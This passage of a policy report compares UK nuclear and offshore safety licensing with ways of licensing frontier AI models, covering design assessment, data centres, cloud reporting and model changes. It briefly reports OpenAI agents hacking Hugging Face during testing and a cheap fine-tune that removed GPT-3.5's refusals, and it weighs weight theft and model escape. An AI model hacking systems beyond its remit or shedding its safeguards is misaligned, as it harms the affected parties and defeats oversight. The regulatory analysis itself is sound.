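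The old rules had gaps because their drafters had oil and gas in mind. HSE (2026), responding to a consultation on the change, said that the 2013 Order covered the injection and storage of carbon dioxide as a gas but not in other phases, such as liquid. The Order didn't cover hydrogen production at sea either. According to *New 2026 CCUS and hydrogen rules for offshore* (2026), a summary by the law firm Burness Paull, the gaps left operators unsure how the safety duties applied to them.

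Ministers closed most of the gaps without a new Act. They used existing powers under the 1974 Act, the only enabling legislation listed on UK Parliament's page for the *Carbon Capture Utilisation and Storage and Offshore Hydrogen Production (Miscellaneous Amendments) Regulations* (2026). The regulations followed the negative procedure, under which they take effect unless either House votes against them. The whole change took about ten months from the start of HSE's consultation in June 2025. The main change to the 2015 Regulations added carbon storage and hydrogen production to the definition of a production installation, which extended the duties to verify, review and follow a safety case to those industries.

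The drafters still had to decide who the duty holder was, which regulator was in charge and when the company had to submit its design notification. For carbon storage, they took the definition of operator from the rules on carbon storage licences. Hydrogen had no equivalent rules, so "licensee" there means the person in control of the installation. HSE regulates both industries alone, without the Secretary of State. Neither industry has an oil field to develop, so the drafters had to rewrite the deadline for design notifications.

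Some carbon storage projects may have no installation. A company could, for example, pipe carbon dioxide from the shore straight to a seabed well. HSE proposed to extend offshore duties to such projects, but four respondents to its consultation doubted that safety case rules were relevant without an installation. The amended 2015 Regulations still define carbon storage operations as activities "associated with an offshore installation" and place the duty to prepare a safety case on an installation's operator or owner. A project without an installation therefore seems to need no safety case. Its licensee must still notify HSE before starting work on a well, and the pipeline comes under separate rules for major accident hazards.

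Adding carbon storage to the list worked well because carbon storage platforms, like oil platforms, have wells, pipes and high pressures and stand in British waters. Ministers could add "running a frontier AI model" to a similar list, but the entry would cover only models run on structures within British jurisdiction.

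## How do these regimes treat things designed, built or run abroad?

Both regimes routinely deal with foreign technology. Sizewell C will use a French reactor design, and a drilling rig built in Singapore can work off Norway one year and off Scotland the next. So a British licence for frontier AI models isn't ruled out just because companies train most of them abroad. Nuclear and offshore law can regulate a foreign reactor or rig because it has to end up somewhere under British control, and its owner needs permission before using it for dangerous work there.

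### Assessing a foreign reactor design

A company that designs reactors can ask British regulators to assess a design before anyone has chosen a site. ONR and the Environment Agency have run this process, called generic design assessment, since 2007. According to ONR's *Guidance to Requesting Parties on the Generic Design Assessment (GDA) process* (2024), four designs had completed it by 2022. One was French, one American, one Japanese and one Chinese.

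The company that sells the reactor usually applies for Generic Design Assessment, alone or with partners. It applies first to the Department for Energy Security and Net Zero, whose *Entry to Generic Design Assessment for Advanced Nuclear Technologies* (2022) sets out what it must send. A company incorporated abroad can apply if it supplies its founding documents, with a certified English translation where necessary. The department looks at each applicant's ownership, finances and security plans, and can refuse an application that conflicts with energy, nuclear or security policy. It expects to decide within three or four months.

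ONR charges the applicant for its work. The designer's home country may restrict what technical information can leave, so ONR won't start until the governments involved have given each other any assurances needed for export licences. A foreign government can therefore delay a British assessment.

| Step | ONR's indicative time | What ONR does |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Initiation | 12 months | Agrees the scope and learns about the design, while the applicant identifies gaps in its evidence |
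| 2. Fundamental assessment | 12 months | Looks for anything that might rule the design out in Britain |
| 3. Detailed assessment | 24 months | Examines samples of the evidence in depth |

An applicant can stop after step 2 and receive a statement of the regulators' findings. Holtec, a US company, has completed that step for its SMR-300, a small reactor it hopes to build at Cottam in Nottinghamshire. According to *Advanced Reactor Hits Key Milestone in Former Coal Plant Transformation*, published by Tomorrow's World Today, the regulators found no fundamental shortfalls across 21 technical areas but listed 14 matters that needed more work.

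If ONR is satisfied at the end of step 3, it issues a design acceptance confirmation, which means it is confident that a company could build and run the reactor safely and securely on any site within the "generic site envelope". The envelope is the range of site conditions that the design assumes, such as possible flood heights and earthquake strengths. If ONR has concerns that are serious but fixable, it can issue an interim confirmation with a list of issues to resolve. If the shortfalls are unacceptable, it issues nothing and publishes its reasons.

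The envelope lets ONR assess a reactor's safety without a site, but someone must still compare the envelope with the actual site. If Estuary Power finds that the worst flood on its stretch of coast would be higher than the design assumes, it must show in its site justification report that the reactor is still acceptable there, which might take more analysis or a redesign. A regulator approving an AI model as a design would need a similar description of the conditions of use that its approval assumed.

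ONR also refuses to assess proposals that are too incomplete. It won't review a plant design that leaves out major safety systems, or a novel control system on its own. It says it can't qualify individual systems "which may be used in a range of applications" because it would lack the context for a balanced judgement. A frontier AI model is meant for a range of applications, so its developer would be asking for roughly the kind of approval that ONR declines to give.

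The confirmation lasts ten years, the usual interval between full safety reviews at an existing plant. It covers a particular version of the design, and ONR may need to look again if the designer makes a change that affects the original assessment. To renew the confirmation, the designer has to review its safety case as a licensee would, and may have to make improvements that have become reasonably practicable since. A company can still propose to build a reactor whose assessment is more than ten years old, but ONR will look again at what has changed, in proportion to the risk. This policy would now apply to a new project using the French design at Sizewell C, which completed its assessment in 2012.

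### Why a design confirmation permits nothing

Generic design assessment is voluntary, and its outcomes aren't legally binding. A company can apply for a site licence with a reactor that has never been through it, but ONR will then review the design during licensing, when a serious problem would cost more to fix. ONR won't license a new power station unless the design meets British standards. It rates an application that starts design review this late as "very high risk" for the applicant, and won't accept an application with no plan for early review.

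The process therefore gives investors certainty. Once ONR has issued a confirmation, it won't reassess the same matters at the site stage unless something relevant has changed. The eventual licensee still has to resolve the "assessment findings", questions that ONR couldn't settle without knowing the site, the operator or the detailed engineering. It also needs a site licence and then ONR's agreement before starting safety-related construction.

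Of the four foreign designs that had completed the assessment by 2022, companies have started building only the French one in Britain. Regulators found the other three acceptable in principle, but no company has the right to build them there. If Britain offered AI developers a similar voluntary assessment, the result would have no legal effect unless Britain also attached a ban to something else.

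### Using a foreign regulator's work

British regulators can use some of the work done for a foreign regulator, as a US company's plans for Hartlepool, in north-east England, show. X-energy's British subsidiary applied in June 2026 for generic design assessment of the Xe-100, a gas-cooled reactor that produces 80 megawatts of electricity. The government told the regulators to begin in September, according to World Nuclear News' *UK regulators to begin Xe-100 design assessment* (2026). X-energy has been dealing with the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission over the design since 2018 and expects to submit documents and safety analyses that the Commission has already reviewed. The British assessment should still take about three years.

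To use foreign work in this way, ONR needs to see the foreign regulator's assessment, which some regulators publish only in heavily redacted form or not at all. The assessment must also cover the design and methods proposed for Britain. If the foreign regulator has disbanded the team that understood the reactor, ONR may find nobody to explain the assessment's conclusions. ONR has cooperation agreements with the US and Canadian regulators that help it get access to documents and specialists.

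The applicant must then compare the foreign evidence with British requirements and say how it will fill the gaps. ONR expects the largest gaps to be in security and in the duty to reduce risk as far as is reasonably practicable, which many countries don't impose in the same form. ONR also wants the applicant to have a UK-based organisation that understands British expectations well enough to explain the submissions.

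ONR thinks previous assessment abroad could at most halve the usual four-year assessment, and only for a mature design. That limit may change, because ONR told ministers in September 2026 that it was making generic design assessment more flexible and expanding its work with foreign regulators, according to *UK nuclear regulators set out plans to implement reforms* (World Nuclear News, 2026). The government expects to finish its wider nuclear reforms by the end of 2027, if Parliament passes the necessary legislation in time.

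In December, the government also endorsed X-energy's plans with the British energy company Centrica for up to 12 reactors at Hartlepool. The Department for Energy Security and Net Zero's *Next generation nuclear project endorsed* (2026) says they could power 1.5 million homes. Even with this endorsement and a home regulator that knows its design, X-energy can't start nuclear construction at Hartlepool until the site is licensed.

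Britain could use foreign safety tests of an AI model on similar terms, if the foreign body had tested the same version and would share its results. Britain would still need a point in the legal process at which to apply its own judgement.

### A drilling rig that enters British waters

An offshore drilling rig is more like an AI model than a reactor is, because its owner can move it from one country's jurisdiction to another's. Suppose a Norwegian company wins a contract to drill in British waters with a rig that was designed and built outside Britain and has operated off Norway under Norwegian supervision for years.

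Regulation 18 of the 2015 Regulations bans the owner from moving the rig in external waters "with a view to its being operated there" until the regulator has accepted a safety case. The owner must send the case at least three months before the move, unless the regulator agrees to a shorter period. The ban starts earlier than it does for a production platform, which can stand in position with people living aboard before its safety case is accepted. It also depends on the owner's purpose, so on the wording of the regulation, a rig being towed through British waters to a job off the Netherlands needs no British safety case.

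The safety case must cover the major hazards of every operation the rig can perform, even if the British contract calls for only one of them. The owner can list these operations from the rig's equipment and engineering limits. An AI developer would find the same duty much harder, because users and testers often discover a model's capabilities after training has finished.

Before the rig enters British waters, its owner must also set up the independent verification scheme for its safety-critical parts. According to *The offshore installations (safety case) regulations 2005*, HSE's guidance for inspectors under the previous regulations, the verification duties start when the rig enters and stop when it leaves. The guidance adds that inspectors regard a continuous, documented history from before the rig's arrival as essential for judging whether it is fit to work in Britain. So British law makes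 no demands on the rig while it is in Norway, but a company that kept poor records there will have trouble bringing it to Britain.

If a rig with an accepted safety case leaves British waters and returns under a new owner, the safety case carries over, as it does when a platform changes operator. A company that brings a production platform from abroad must send the regulator a relocation notification, early enough to act on its comments, and get a safety case accepted before operating the platform.

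HSE has had to decide which other foreign vessels count as installations. Shuttle tankers, which carry oil away from platforms, usually don't, but the same ship becomes an installation if it stays permanently on station to store oil. A heavy-lift vessel, which carries large cranes, may also become one if a company hires it mainly to house a platform's workers. In doubtful cases, inspectors read the vessel's contract to see what it is there to do.

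### Documents in Britain and policies that reach abroad

Under regulation 27, a rig's foreign owner must give the regulator a British address when it sends the rig's safety case, and must keep copies of the current case, review summaries and audit reports there. It must keep the verification records at the same address, and copies of the main safety documents on the rig. Inspectors can therefore read the documents without travelling to the owner's offices abroad or to the rig. The Regulations don't require the owner to form a British company. HSE can stop the rig working if the owner ignores HSE, so it has less need of a local company to punish.

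Regulation 7 requires a company with duties for an installation in British waters to write a policy for preventing major accidents that covers its installations outside the European Union as well as those in British waters. The company must put the policy into effect throughout its offshore oil and gas operations. A company with rigs off Aberdeen and Brazil, for example, needs a policy covering both. The mention of the European Union comes from the directive that the Regulations implement.

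This duty is the nearest that offshore law comes to regulating a company's conduct worldwide. It doesn't give HSE control over the Brazilian rig, which needs no British safety case. The company would also stop being a duty holder under the Regulations if it moved the Aberdeen rig elsewhere and had no other installation in British waters. Parliament could put a similar duty on an AI developer with some licensed activity in Britain, and require a safety policy that also covered training and internal use abroad.

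### Parts from foreign factories

Some reactor parts take so long to make that companies order them years ahead. The standard example is the reactor pressure vessel, the thick steel container that holds the fuel. Suppose Estuary Power's reactor supplier orders one from a forge in Japan before Estuary Power has its site licence, or even before the supplier knows who the licensee will be. The eventual licensee will have to accept a vessel it had no part in ordering, and use the manufacturing records to persuade ONR that it is sound.

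ONR prefers the purchaser to get a "licensee certificate", in which an independent third party vouches for its management and quality checks. ONR also usually asks the purchaser to write access for ONR inspectors into the supply contracts, wherever the supplier is and however many subcontractors are involved. British inspectors have no general right to enter a Japanese forge, so their right of access comes from the contract. The forge accepts this term because it wants the order, and the purchaser insists on it because it may not be able to use a vessel that ONR can't check.

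Section 6 of the Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974, as ONR summarises it, also requires those responsible for designing and making, importing or supplying an article for use at work to ensure that it is safe to use. ONR can enforce this for items meant exclusively or mainly for British nuclear sites. The importer's duty is useful when the manufacturer is out of reach, because whoever brings the vessel into the country can be held responsible for it.

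### Nuclear ships and foreign fallout

A reactor can enter Britain without a site licence if it arrives as part of a ship, under the 1965 Act's exception for means of transport. Nuclear-powered merchant ships are regulated separately by the Merchant Shipping (Nuclear Ships) Regulations 2022, which follow SOLAS, the main international treaty on safety at sea. Only a handful of civilian nuclear ships have ever sailed, so few ports have dealt with one.

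Under SOLAS, the country where a ship is registered approves its reactor and certifies the ship. The governments of countries it plans to visit must receive its safety assessment early enough to evaluate it, and they can inspect the ship before it enters port and while it is there. The value of this arrangement to the host country depends on how thorough the ship's own country has been. The treaty doesn't cover warships.

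A British licence cannot cover a reactor abroad, even though an accident there can harm people in Britain. After a reactor at Chernobyl in the Soviet Union exploded in April 1986, rain brought radioactive caesium down on hill farms in Wales, Scotland and northern England, more than 1,000 miles away. The government restricted the movement and sale of sheep on thousands of farms, and lifted the last restrictions only in 2012.

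Soviet officials said nothing in public about the Chernobyl accident until Swedish scientists detected the fallout two days later. Later in 1986, governments agreed the Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident, which requires a country to warn any other country that an accident might affect. Compensation falls under other treaties, such as the Paris Convention of 1960, to which Britain and France both belong. It makes a reactor's operator liable for the damage and normally sends claims to the courts of the country where the accident happened. The Soviet Union belonged to no such treaty and paid British farmers nothing, so British taxpayers compensated them. These treaties can give Britain a warning and sometimes money, but no say in whether a foreign reactor runs.

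### What would count as an AI model arriving

Both regimes can cover things designed and made abroad, because somebody must build the reactor on British land or bring the rig into British waters. To license AI the same way, Parliament would have to find an equivalent step in how a developer provides a model, and the Texas, California and Ireland example includes several possibilities.

| What happens | Nearest physical case | What enters Britain |
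|---|---|---|
| The developer copies its model to a data centre in Britain | A rig entering British waters | The model itself |
| Someone in Manchester downloads the open-weight version | Importing a part | A copy under that person's control |
| A data centre in Ireland answers a user in Leeds | Electricity from a French reactor, through an undersea cable | The reply |
| Staff in California use the model internally | A reactor running in Normandy | Nothing, unless the model causes harm here |

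Copying a model's weights to a British data centre is the closest match to regulation 18. Parliament could ban a developer from loading a frontier model onto computers in Britain until a regulator had accepted a safety case, and could require the developer to submit the case three months before loading. But the developer could avoid these rules by keeping its model abroad. A rig has to come to the North Sea because the oil is there, whereas a model in Ireland can serve customers in Leeds.

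Downloading an open-weight model from abroad brings a copy into Britain. But an importer of pressure vessels is a business that can demand manufacturing records and refuse a bad vessel, while the people who download a model, perhaps thousands of them, have no way of checking it. The importer's duty would be more realistic for a company that built the model into a product and sold it in Britain.

When a model runs in the Irish data centre, its replies reach Britain but the model and the machines stay in Ireland. British homes already use electricity from French reactors that ONR has never licensed, and this causes no difficulty because the danger stays at the reactor. An AI model's reply may itself be dangerous, for example if it contains working code for attacking a hospital's computers. This gives Britain a reason to control the AI service, and that reason doesn't apply to imported electricity.

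Parliament could still create a legal equivalent of a rig's arrival by requiring permission before a developer first offers a model to users in Britain. The developer would know the date and could apply three months earlier, as a rig owner does. The licence would then attach to supply, and inspectors would have no visible sign of a breach comparable to a rig's arrival.

A model trained in Texas and used only inside the company in California is never brought into Britain. If it escaped and damaged British systems, Britain would be in much the same position as after Chernobyl, with no licence to revoke. It would not even have the warning that the 1986 treaty now requires after a nuclear accident.

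## Could the licence attach to the data centre?

A large AI data centre is the closest thing in frontier AI to a nuclear power station. It costs billions of pounds, can't move, and uses as much electricity as a city. Britain could follow the nuclear model and ban anyone from running such a site without a licence from a regulator. But few of the models that worry MPs need a large site in Britain.

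### The largest sites

The research organisation Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* ranks sites by the power available to their computing equipment. In November 2026 the largest was the Anthropic-Amazon site at New Carlisle, Indiana, with about 1,037 megawatts, followed by Colossus 2 with about 946 and OpenAI's Stargate site at Abilene, Texas, with about 824. For comparison, San Diego uses about 800 megawatts on average. Microsoft is building a site in Wisconsin that should reach 2,263 megawatts in 2028.

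Companies can't easily hide buildings of this size. Epoch AI finds them through company announcements, permits and satellite images, and often estimates their power from the visible cooling equipment. It reckons that about 80% of its estimates fall within a factor of 1.4 of the true figure. A regulator with a right of entry could get more accurate figures.

The outside of the building reveals much less about the work inside. Epoch AI notes that companies may use these sites to experiment on, train and deploy models, and one site can run many jobs at once for different users. An inspector who finds a reactor knows roughly what could go wrong, but one who finds 100,000 AI chips still has to ask what they are being used for, and that may change within a week.

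### What a licence would catch in Britain

*Data Centres and Britain's AI Future* (Balavadze, 2026) counts 565 data centres in Britain, but puts the country's computing capacity per person at only about a third of the American level. *Data centres* (Clark, Woodhouse and colleagues, 2026), a briefing for MPs, puts total capacity at about 2 gigawatts, roughly twice that of New Carlisle. Companies built most of it for other kinds of computing. An older estimate from the Tony Blair Institute, a think tank, reported in UKTN's *Urgent overhaul of UK AI infrastructure needed, report warns* (2025), gave Britain 3% of the computing power that an AI-led economy needs worldwide.

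The government wants at least 6 gigawatts of data centre capacity by 2030. It has designated five AI Growth Zones, areas that can support data centres of more than 500 megawatts and offer them faster grid connections and cheaper electricity. A £10 billion campus at Blyth in Northumberland could house up to ten data centres. The largest approved site is at Elsham in North Lincolnshire. It won approval in March 2026 and could reach 1,000 megawatts, according to the Royal Geographical Society. If companies trained frontier models at Elsham or Blyth, a data centre licence would give a regulator control over that training.

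| What a developer does | Would a British data centre licence apply? |
|---|---|
| Trains a model in Texas | No |
| Uses it internally in California | No |
| Answers users in Leeds from Ireland | No |
| Answers users in Berlin from Blyth | Yes |
| Trains a model partly at Elsham and partly in Texas | Only to the work at Elsham |
| Publishes weights that someone runs on two servers in Manchester | Only if the licence covered very small sites |

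The licence would therefore cover none of the four activities in the US company example. It would cover a service hosted in Northumberland with no British users, but not one hosted in Ireland with millions of them.

Unlike an oil company, a developer can set up wherever it finds chips and power, and developers already have reasons to build outside Britain. In October 2026, Microsoft pulled out of a planned £2 billion AI data centre at Loughton in Essex. According to Legal 500's *Power For A Promise* (2026), the local network operator had reportedly warned that enough power might not arrive until the early to mid-2030s. Clark and colleagues also cite the Social Market Foundation, another think tank, which found that powering a data centre costs four times as much in Britain as in the United States.

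Some customers may insist on a British site. The government thinks that defence, the NHS and other critical services can't keep relying almost entirely on data centres overseas. If it required those services to use models hosted in Britain, a data centre licence would cover the copies they used. The government could also set safety terms for those models in its contracts, without a licence.

### Why the danger doesn't stay in the building

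A nuclear site licence works partly because fuel, though not fixed in place like an oil well, is hard to move. Used fuel is heavy and dangerously radioactive, so it travels in shielded containers, and the licensee must keep a record of each consignment. A stock check should show if any is missing.

Model weights can be copied over a network. A one-terabyte file takes about 13 minutes to send at 10 gigabits per second, an ordinary speed between data centres. The original stays where it was, so a stock check would not reveal that someone abroad had a complete copy.

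A site regulator could still make theft harder. If the operator capped unusual outbound traffic at 10 megabits per second, copying out the same file would take more than nine days, which would give security staff time to notice. Text replies are small, so customers might not notice the limit. Anthropic announced controls on outbound traffic in May 2025 to protect its model weights. A British licence could require such controls, along with guards, background checks and restricted access to the server halls. Preventing theft is probably the strongest use for a data centre licence, since physical access matters and an inspector can check it. But a developer may keep copies of its weights in several countries, and a thief would target the one with the weakest protection.

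The developer can also move the work. If ONR shuts down a reactor, the operator can't restart the chain reaction in another country. If an AI regulator suspended the licence for Blyth, the developer could send its users' requests to another data centre that held the weights, though users might notice slightly slower replies.

Running a copy also takes far less equipment than training the model. Two servers, each with eight high-end AI chips, have enough memory for a trillion-weight model at one byte per weight. They draw roughly 20 kilowatts at full load, about as much as three home car chargers and around one fifty-thousandth of New Carlisle's capacity. Serving millions of people takes far more equipment, but a criminal group needs to serve only a few. A licence limited to sites of 100 megawatts would miss such a group, while one that covered every pair of servers would include universities,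 hospitals and small businesses.

### The landlord, the chip owner and the developer

A nuclear licensee must be the controlling mind on its site, but at an AI data centre several companies may each control part of what happens. Clark and colleagues distinguish enterprise data centres, which one organisation owns and runs for itself, from co-location centres, whose operators rent space to customers. Big cloud companies such as Amazon, Microsoft and Google run their own very large sites and sell computing on them.

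Epoch AI lists SpaceXAI as the owner of the Colossus 1 data centre and Anthropic, a rival developer of frontier models, as its user. If the site were in Britain and the licence attached to its owner, SpaceXAI would have to write a safety case for Anthropic's model. Anthropic would be reluctant to hand over the necessary test results, and SpaceXAI would have no authority to change the model if the results were unsatisfactory.

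Parliament could instead license the developer, as the data centre's tenant. The developer knows the model and could write the safety case, but it may not control the locks, the power supply or the other tenants. Two licences would solve this, one for the building's security and one for the model running inside. The model's safety case would then have little to do with the building, which would mainly connect the developer to the UK.

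In an emergency, an inspector could still order the building's operator to disconnect a customer's machines, which the operator could do without understanding the model. The order would stop only the copies running in that building.

### Training one model at several sites

Developers can also spread training itself over several buildings, which makes it harder for one country to control a run by licensing a site. In ordinary training, thousands of chips share their results after each small adjustment to the weights, so that they all start the next one from the same numbers. This takes very fast connections, so developers want the chips in one place.

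Big companies have been relaxing this constraint for years. Google trained its Gemini Ultra model across several data centres in 2023, using its own high-speed network. In November 2025, Microsoft said it was linking its new Atlanta site to the one in Wisconsin so that they could train models together. The separate buildings are still enormous, and regulators could find them all.

Other researchers have tried training over ordinary internet connections, mostly with methods based on DiLoCo, which Douillard and colleagues at Google DeepMind published in 2023. Each site trains its own copy of the model for hundreds of steps before the sites combine their changes. In the original experiments, this matched ordinary training while sending 500 times less data.

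Prime Intellect, a US start-up, used a version of the method to train INTELLECT-1, a model with 10 billion weights, on machines spread across three continents. According to its technical report from late 2024, the chips spent about 96% of their time on useful work when all the machines were in the United States, and about 83% when they were on different continents. In 2025, the company used scattered machines to further train an existing model with 32 billion weights through trial and error. Trial-and-error training suits distant machines because each can work through many practice problems before sending back results. *Covenant-72B* (2026) describes a larger experiment, in which participants trained a model with 72 billion weights from scratch over the internet.

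These models are still small by frontier standards. A common rule of thumb estimates the calculations used in training by multiplying the number of weights by the number of tokens (words or parts of words) in the training text, then by six. That gives about 6 × 10²² for INTELLECT-1, which trained on a trillion tokens, and roughly 5 × 10²³ for the 2026 model, which trained on about 1.1 trillion. EU law presumes that a model poses systemic risk above 10²⁵, about 20 times the larger figure, and the biggest developers are well past that level.

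A hidden network of small sites therefore looks unlikely to produce a frontier model soon, though the gap narrowed a good deal between 2024 and 2026. A more immediate problem for a British regulator would be a company that trained a model partly at Elsham and partly in Texas. The regulator could stop the British part, but the company could finish the run in Texas. If the licence applied only above a threshold of computing at a single site, the company could also keep its British share just below it.

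### Making cloud companies check their customers

Some researchers would put duties on the companies that supply computing power, without licensing each building. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist, Egan and colleagues, 2024) proposed that these companies protect models from theft, keep records of large customers, check some of what customers report and help to enforce the rules. A cloud company would have to know who was renting thousands of chips, much as a bank has to know whose money it holds. It would report very large training runs to the government and could cut off a customer that broke the law.

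The US Commerce Department proposed something similar in January 2024. American cloud companies would have had to verify foreign customers' identities and report when those customers trained large models that could help with cyberattacks. The reporting requirement was based partly on an executive order that President Trump revoked a year later.

One objection is that cloud companies promise not to look at their customers' work. Heim and colleagues answer that a provider may not need to. It already knows how many chips a customer uses and for how long, and can measure how much data passes between the chips. Training a large model produces a different pattern from hosting a website, so the provider could spot a probable training run without reading the customer's files. These measurements would be much weaker evidence of whether the model was dangerous.

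Customers could also split a run among several providers, none of which would see the whole. The government could compare the providers' reports if they all had to report. A harder case is a developer that owns its data centres, as Google does, because it would be reporting on itself.

The main difficulty for Britain is again location. A reporting duty on data centres in Britain would not cover the Texas run. Parliament could require any cloud company that does business in Britain to report large training runs anywhere in the world. This rule would have some force because Amazon and Microsoft have a lot of British business to lose. But they also have confidentiality agreements with customers and obligations under American law, and the American government might object to Britain collecting this information.

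A reporting duty would also not be a licence, because a developer could start training as soon as it found a provider. Ministers would learn that a large run was under way, which may be more than they now know about foreign runs.

### What British law requires of data centres

The government designated data centres as critical national infrastructure in September 2024, but this did not require operators to get a licence. Britain's main cyber security rules for essential services, the Network and Information Systems Regulations 2018, do not yet cover data centres as a sector. Clause 4 of the *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2025) would add them. As introduced, the Bill covered data centres with at least 1 megawatt of computing load, or at least 10 megawatts if a company ran the centre only for itself.

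Operators would have to manage risks to their networks and systems. They would also have to notify their regulator of a significant incident within 24 hours, send a fuller report within 72 hours and warn customers who might be affected, according to Mondaq's *UK to update cyber security regime with Cyber Security and Resilience Bill*.

These duties exist to keep services running. A UK government factsheet gives the example of a hospital trust that had to spend an unplanned £1.4 million on technology after a failure disrupted patient care. A government speaker in the Lords called the existing regulations "a targeted security intervention", according to Westminster Brief. A data centre whose own systems stayed secure and online could comply in full while hosting a model that helped people attack hospitals.

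None of this is in force yet. Miller recounts that MPs were still debating the Bill in late November 2026, after the Lords had added the clause on AI agents. In *Regulating data centres*, the law firm Gowling WLG expects secondary legislation to bring the provisions into force later, with time for operators to prepare.

In October 2026 the government also published a voluntary Data Centre Covenant. It sets five tests, on energy costs, local communities, the environment, jobs and suppliers, and security. "Strategic" data centres that meet them can get help to connect to the grid sooner. The security test includes sharing information with the government and the National Cyber Security Centre. Ministers could add a test on the safety of the models that a site trains or hosts, and operators who had waited years for power would have a strong reason to accept it. The new test would apply only to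 companies that wanted to build in Britain.

Singapore has gone further. Its parliament passed a law on 7 October 2026 that requires a licence to run a data centre with a computing load of at least 3 megawatts, and these sites must meet energy-efficiency standards. Large co-location and cloud sites of at least 10 megawatts need a separate licence for security and resilience, according to CNA's *MPs back tighter data centre regulations but raise questions on competitiveness, sustainability*. The Straits Times' *Major data centres to meet stricter security, resilience rules* lists fire, flood and power cuts among the risks the law covers. A government can therefore license data centres, but these licences, like the British Bill, concern the buildings and the continuity of the service.

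Singapore also licenses major cloud companies whose revenue from users in the country averages at least S$100 million a year over three years. A revenue test like this would fit a foreign AI service better than one based on megawatts.

The British Bill could reach some foreign developers as suppliers to data centres. On Smith's reading of the government's AI amendment, if a data centre or an energy company used an AI model, the model's developer could come within the Bill as a critical supplier. A data centre might, for example, use a model to control its cooling. As under the offshore rules for safety-critical software, the developer would matter because the site depended on its product. This route would miss a developer that only rented chips at the data centre, however dangerous its model was, because it would be a customer rather than a supplier.

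## Could the licence attach to the model?

A licence attached to the model would still apply if the model moved to another data centre. A regulator would assess a particular model, and nobody could do the licensed activity with it until the regulator agreed. Britain already licenses medicines this way, including many that companies develop and make abroad. AI models are harder to license this way because developers keep changing them and anyone with the weights can easily copy them.

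### Permission to train, to release, or both

A training licence has to come before the model exists, so the regulator would judge a plan. It could ask how much computing the developer will use, what it expects the model to be able to do and how it will protect the weights. A release licence comes later and can rely on tests of the finished model, but by then the developer's staff may have been using it for months.

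*Frontier AI Regulation* (2023), by Markus Anderljung and colleagues, proposed a government licence to deploy a frontier model widely, and possibly another to develop one. They thought licensing might become justified if models became a severe enough threat to public safety. They doubted that a deployment licence would be sufficient for the most dangerous models, since someone could steal or leak a model before its release. OpenAI's agents later hacked Hugging Face during testing, which is another reason to doubt that a deployment licence would be sufficient.

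Two years later, *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) set out how control over training might increase in stages. Companies would first have to tell the government about planned frontier training runs. As the risks grew, they might have to submit a structured case that a run was acceptably safe, and eventually wait for approval, as companies already do before launching a rocket. Frontier runs cost so much that developers plan them well in advance, which gives a regulator time to review them. But the US company in the running example trains its model in Texas, so a British approval requirement would have no more connection with the run than a data centre licence would.

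*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) suggests building the permission into the chips. Chips could be designed not to work in a very large training run without a digital licence from some authority, or without that authority's signature on the particular run. The licence could expire after a set time, and the authority could decline to renew it for a developer that broke the rules. This would work abroad as well as in Britain. It would also give a great deal of power to whoever issued the licences, and Britain would need the agreement of the countries that design and make the chips to have any share in that power.

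Other proposals would license the use of a model in a particular setting. *AI Deployment Authorisation* (2026) would score each deployment for risk, alignment (roughly, whether the system does what people intend), effects on third parties, control and ease of auditing. The same model might be permitted to summarise case notes in a hospital but not to prescribe drugs there. A nuclear site licence is needed before construction, so the paper goes too far in claiming that every other safety-critical technology relies on certification at deployment.

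Cloud companies already run private versions of this. They can give access to one organisation, project or account, and withdraw it later. *Beyond Training* (2026) rates the method as ready now, and notes that Google requires customers to consent explicitly before using some advanced models. A regulator could require such controls, but they only work while the company keeps the weights to itself.

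Whichever activity the licence covered, the developer would probably have to submit a safety case. Marie Buhl and colleagues say in *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) that a safety case must specify its scope, the conditions under which its argument holds. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), which draws on older safety-critical industries, treats the case as something to maintain throughout the system's life.

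The scope of a model licence is a problem because a file of weights has no operating environment. The regulator would have to approve the model together with stated conditions of use, as ONR does with a reactor design and its site envelope.

### When is it a different model?

If a licence attached to a model, the regulator would need a rule for how much the model could change before it needed a new licence. The strictest rule would identify the model by a digital fingerprint, a short code calculated from the model's file. Changing even one weight would change the code, and inspectors could check it in minutes. But a developer would need a new licence after every small correction, and anyone who wanted to pass off a licensed model as a different one could do so by altering a single weight.

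A licence tied to the model's name would be too loose, because developers often update a model and keep the name. Several of the changes that matter leave the weights unchanged.

| Change | What happens | Do the weights change? | Does the training total rise? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Further training | The developer resumes training, often on new data | Yes | Yes, perhaps by a lot |
| Fine-tuning | Someone trains the model briefly for a task or style | Yes | Usually by very little |
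| New tools | The model gets a web browser, say, or a company's email account | No | No |
| Longer inference budget | The model may use more computing on each request | No | No |
| New system prompt | Someone rewrites the standing instructions that precede each user's request | No | No |

The size of a change to a model is a poor guide to its effect on safety. In 2023, Qi and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo on ten harmful examples for less than 20 US cents, and the model then complied with requests it had previously refused. Giving a model new tools can matter as much. A model that could only describe how to break into a hospital's network might be able to attempt the break-in once it can run programs and connect to the internet.

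European Commission guidelines from July 2025 say that, as a rule of thumb, a company that modifies someone else's model becomes the provider of a new one if the modification uses more than a third of the computing that went into the original. This exempts small businesses that adapt a model for their customers, but it also exempts the 20-cent fine-tune.

Offshore law offers a better test. Under regulation 24, the test is whether a revision makes a material change to the safety case, so moving a platform counts even if the platform itself is unaltered. The equivalent test for AI would be whether a change undermines something in the accepted safety case. If the case relied on the model having no internet access, adding a browser would be material even though the weights stay the same. Correcting a spelling mistake in the system prompt would not be material.

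The test would leave the developer to decide, at least at first, whether a change was material, and the developer would be under commercial pressure to decide that it was not. Offshore, an independent verifier comments on material changes, and an AI regime would need something similar. It would also need a faster procedure, because an oil company normally submits a material revision three months ahead, and a developer that waited that long to fix a safeguard would leave users exposed. The safety case could instead set limits within which the developer may make changes freely, as operating rules do for a reactor, and the regulator would step in only when a change went beyond them.

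ONR's confirmation of a reactor design lasts ten years, which would be far too long for a model. A reactor design is expected to change slowly, and its physics doesn't change at all. A model may be obsolete within a year or two, and people can find new ways around its safeguards within days of release. A licence of six or twelve months would be more realistic, with a duty to report serious new findings between renewals.

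### Counting the computing

Before asking any of this, a regulator has to know which models need a licence, and it can't fully assess every model to find out. Lawmakers have therefore used the amount of computing that goes into training as a first filter. More computing has generally produced more capable models, and a developer can estimate the total before training starts.

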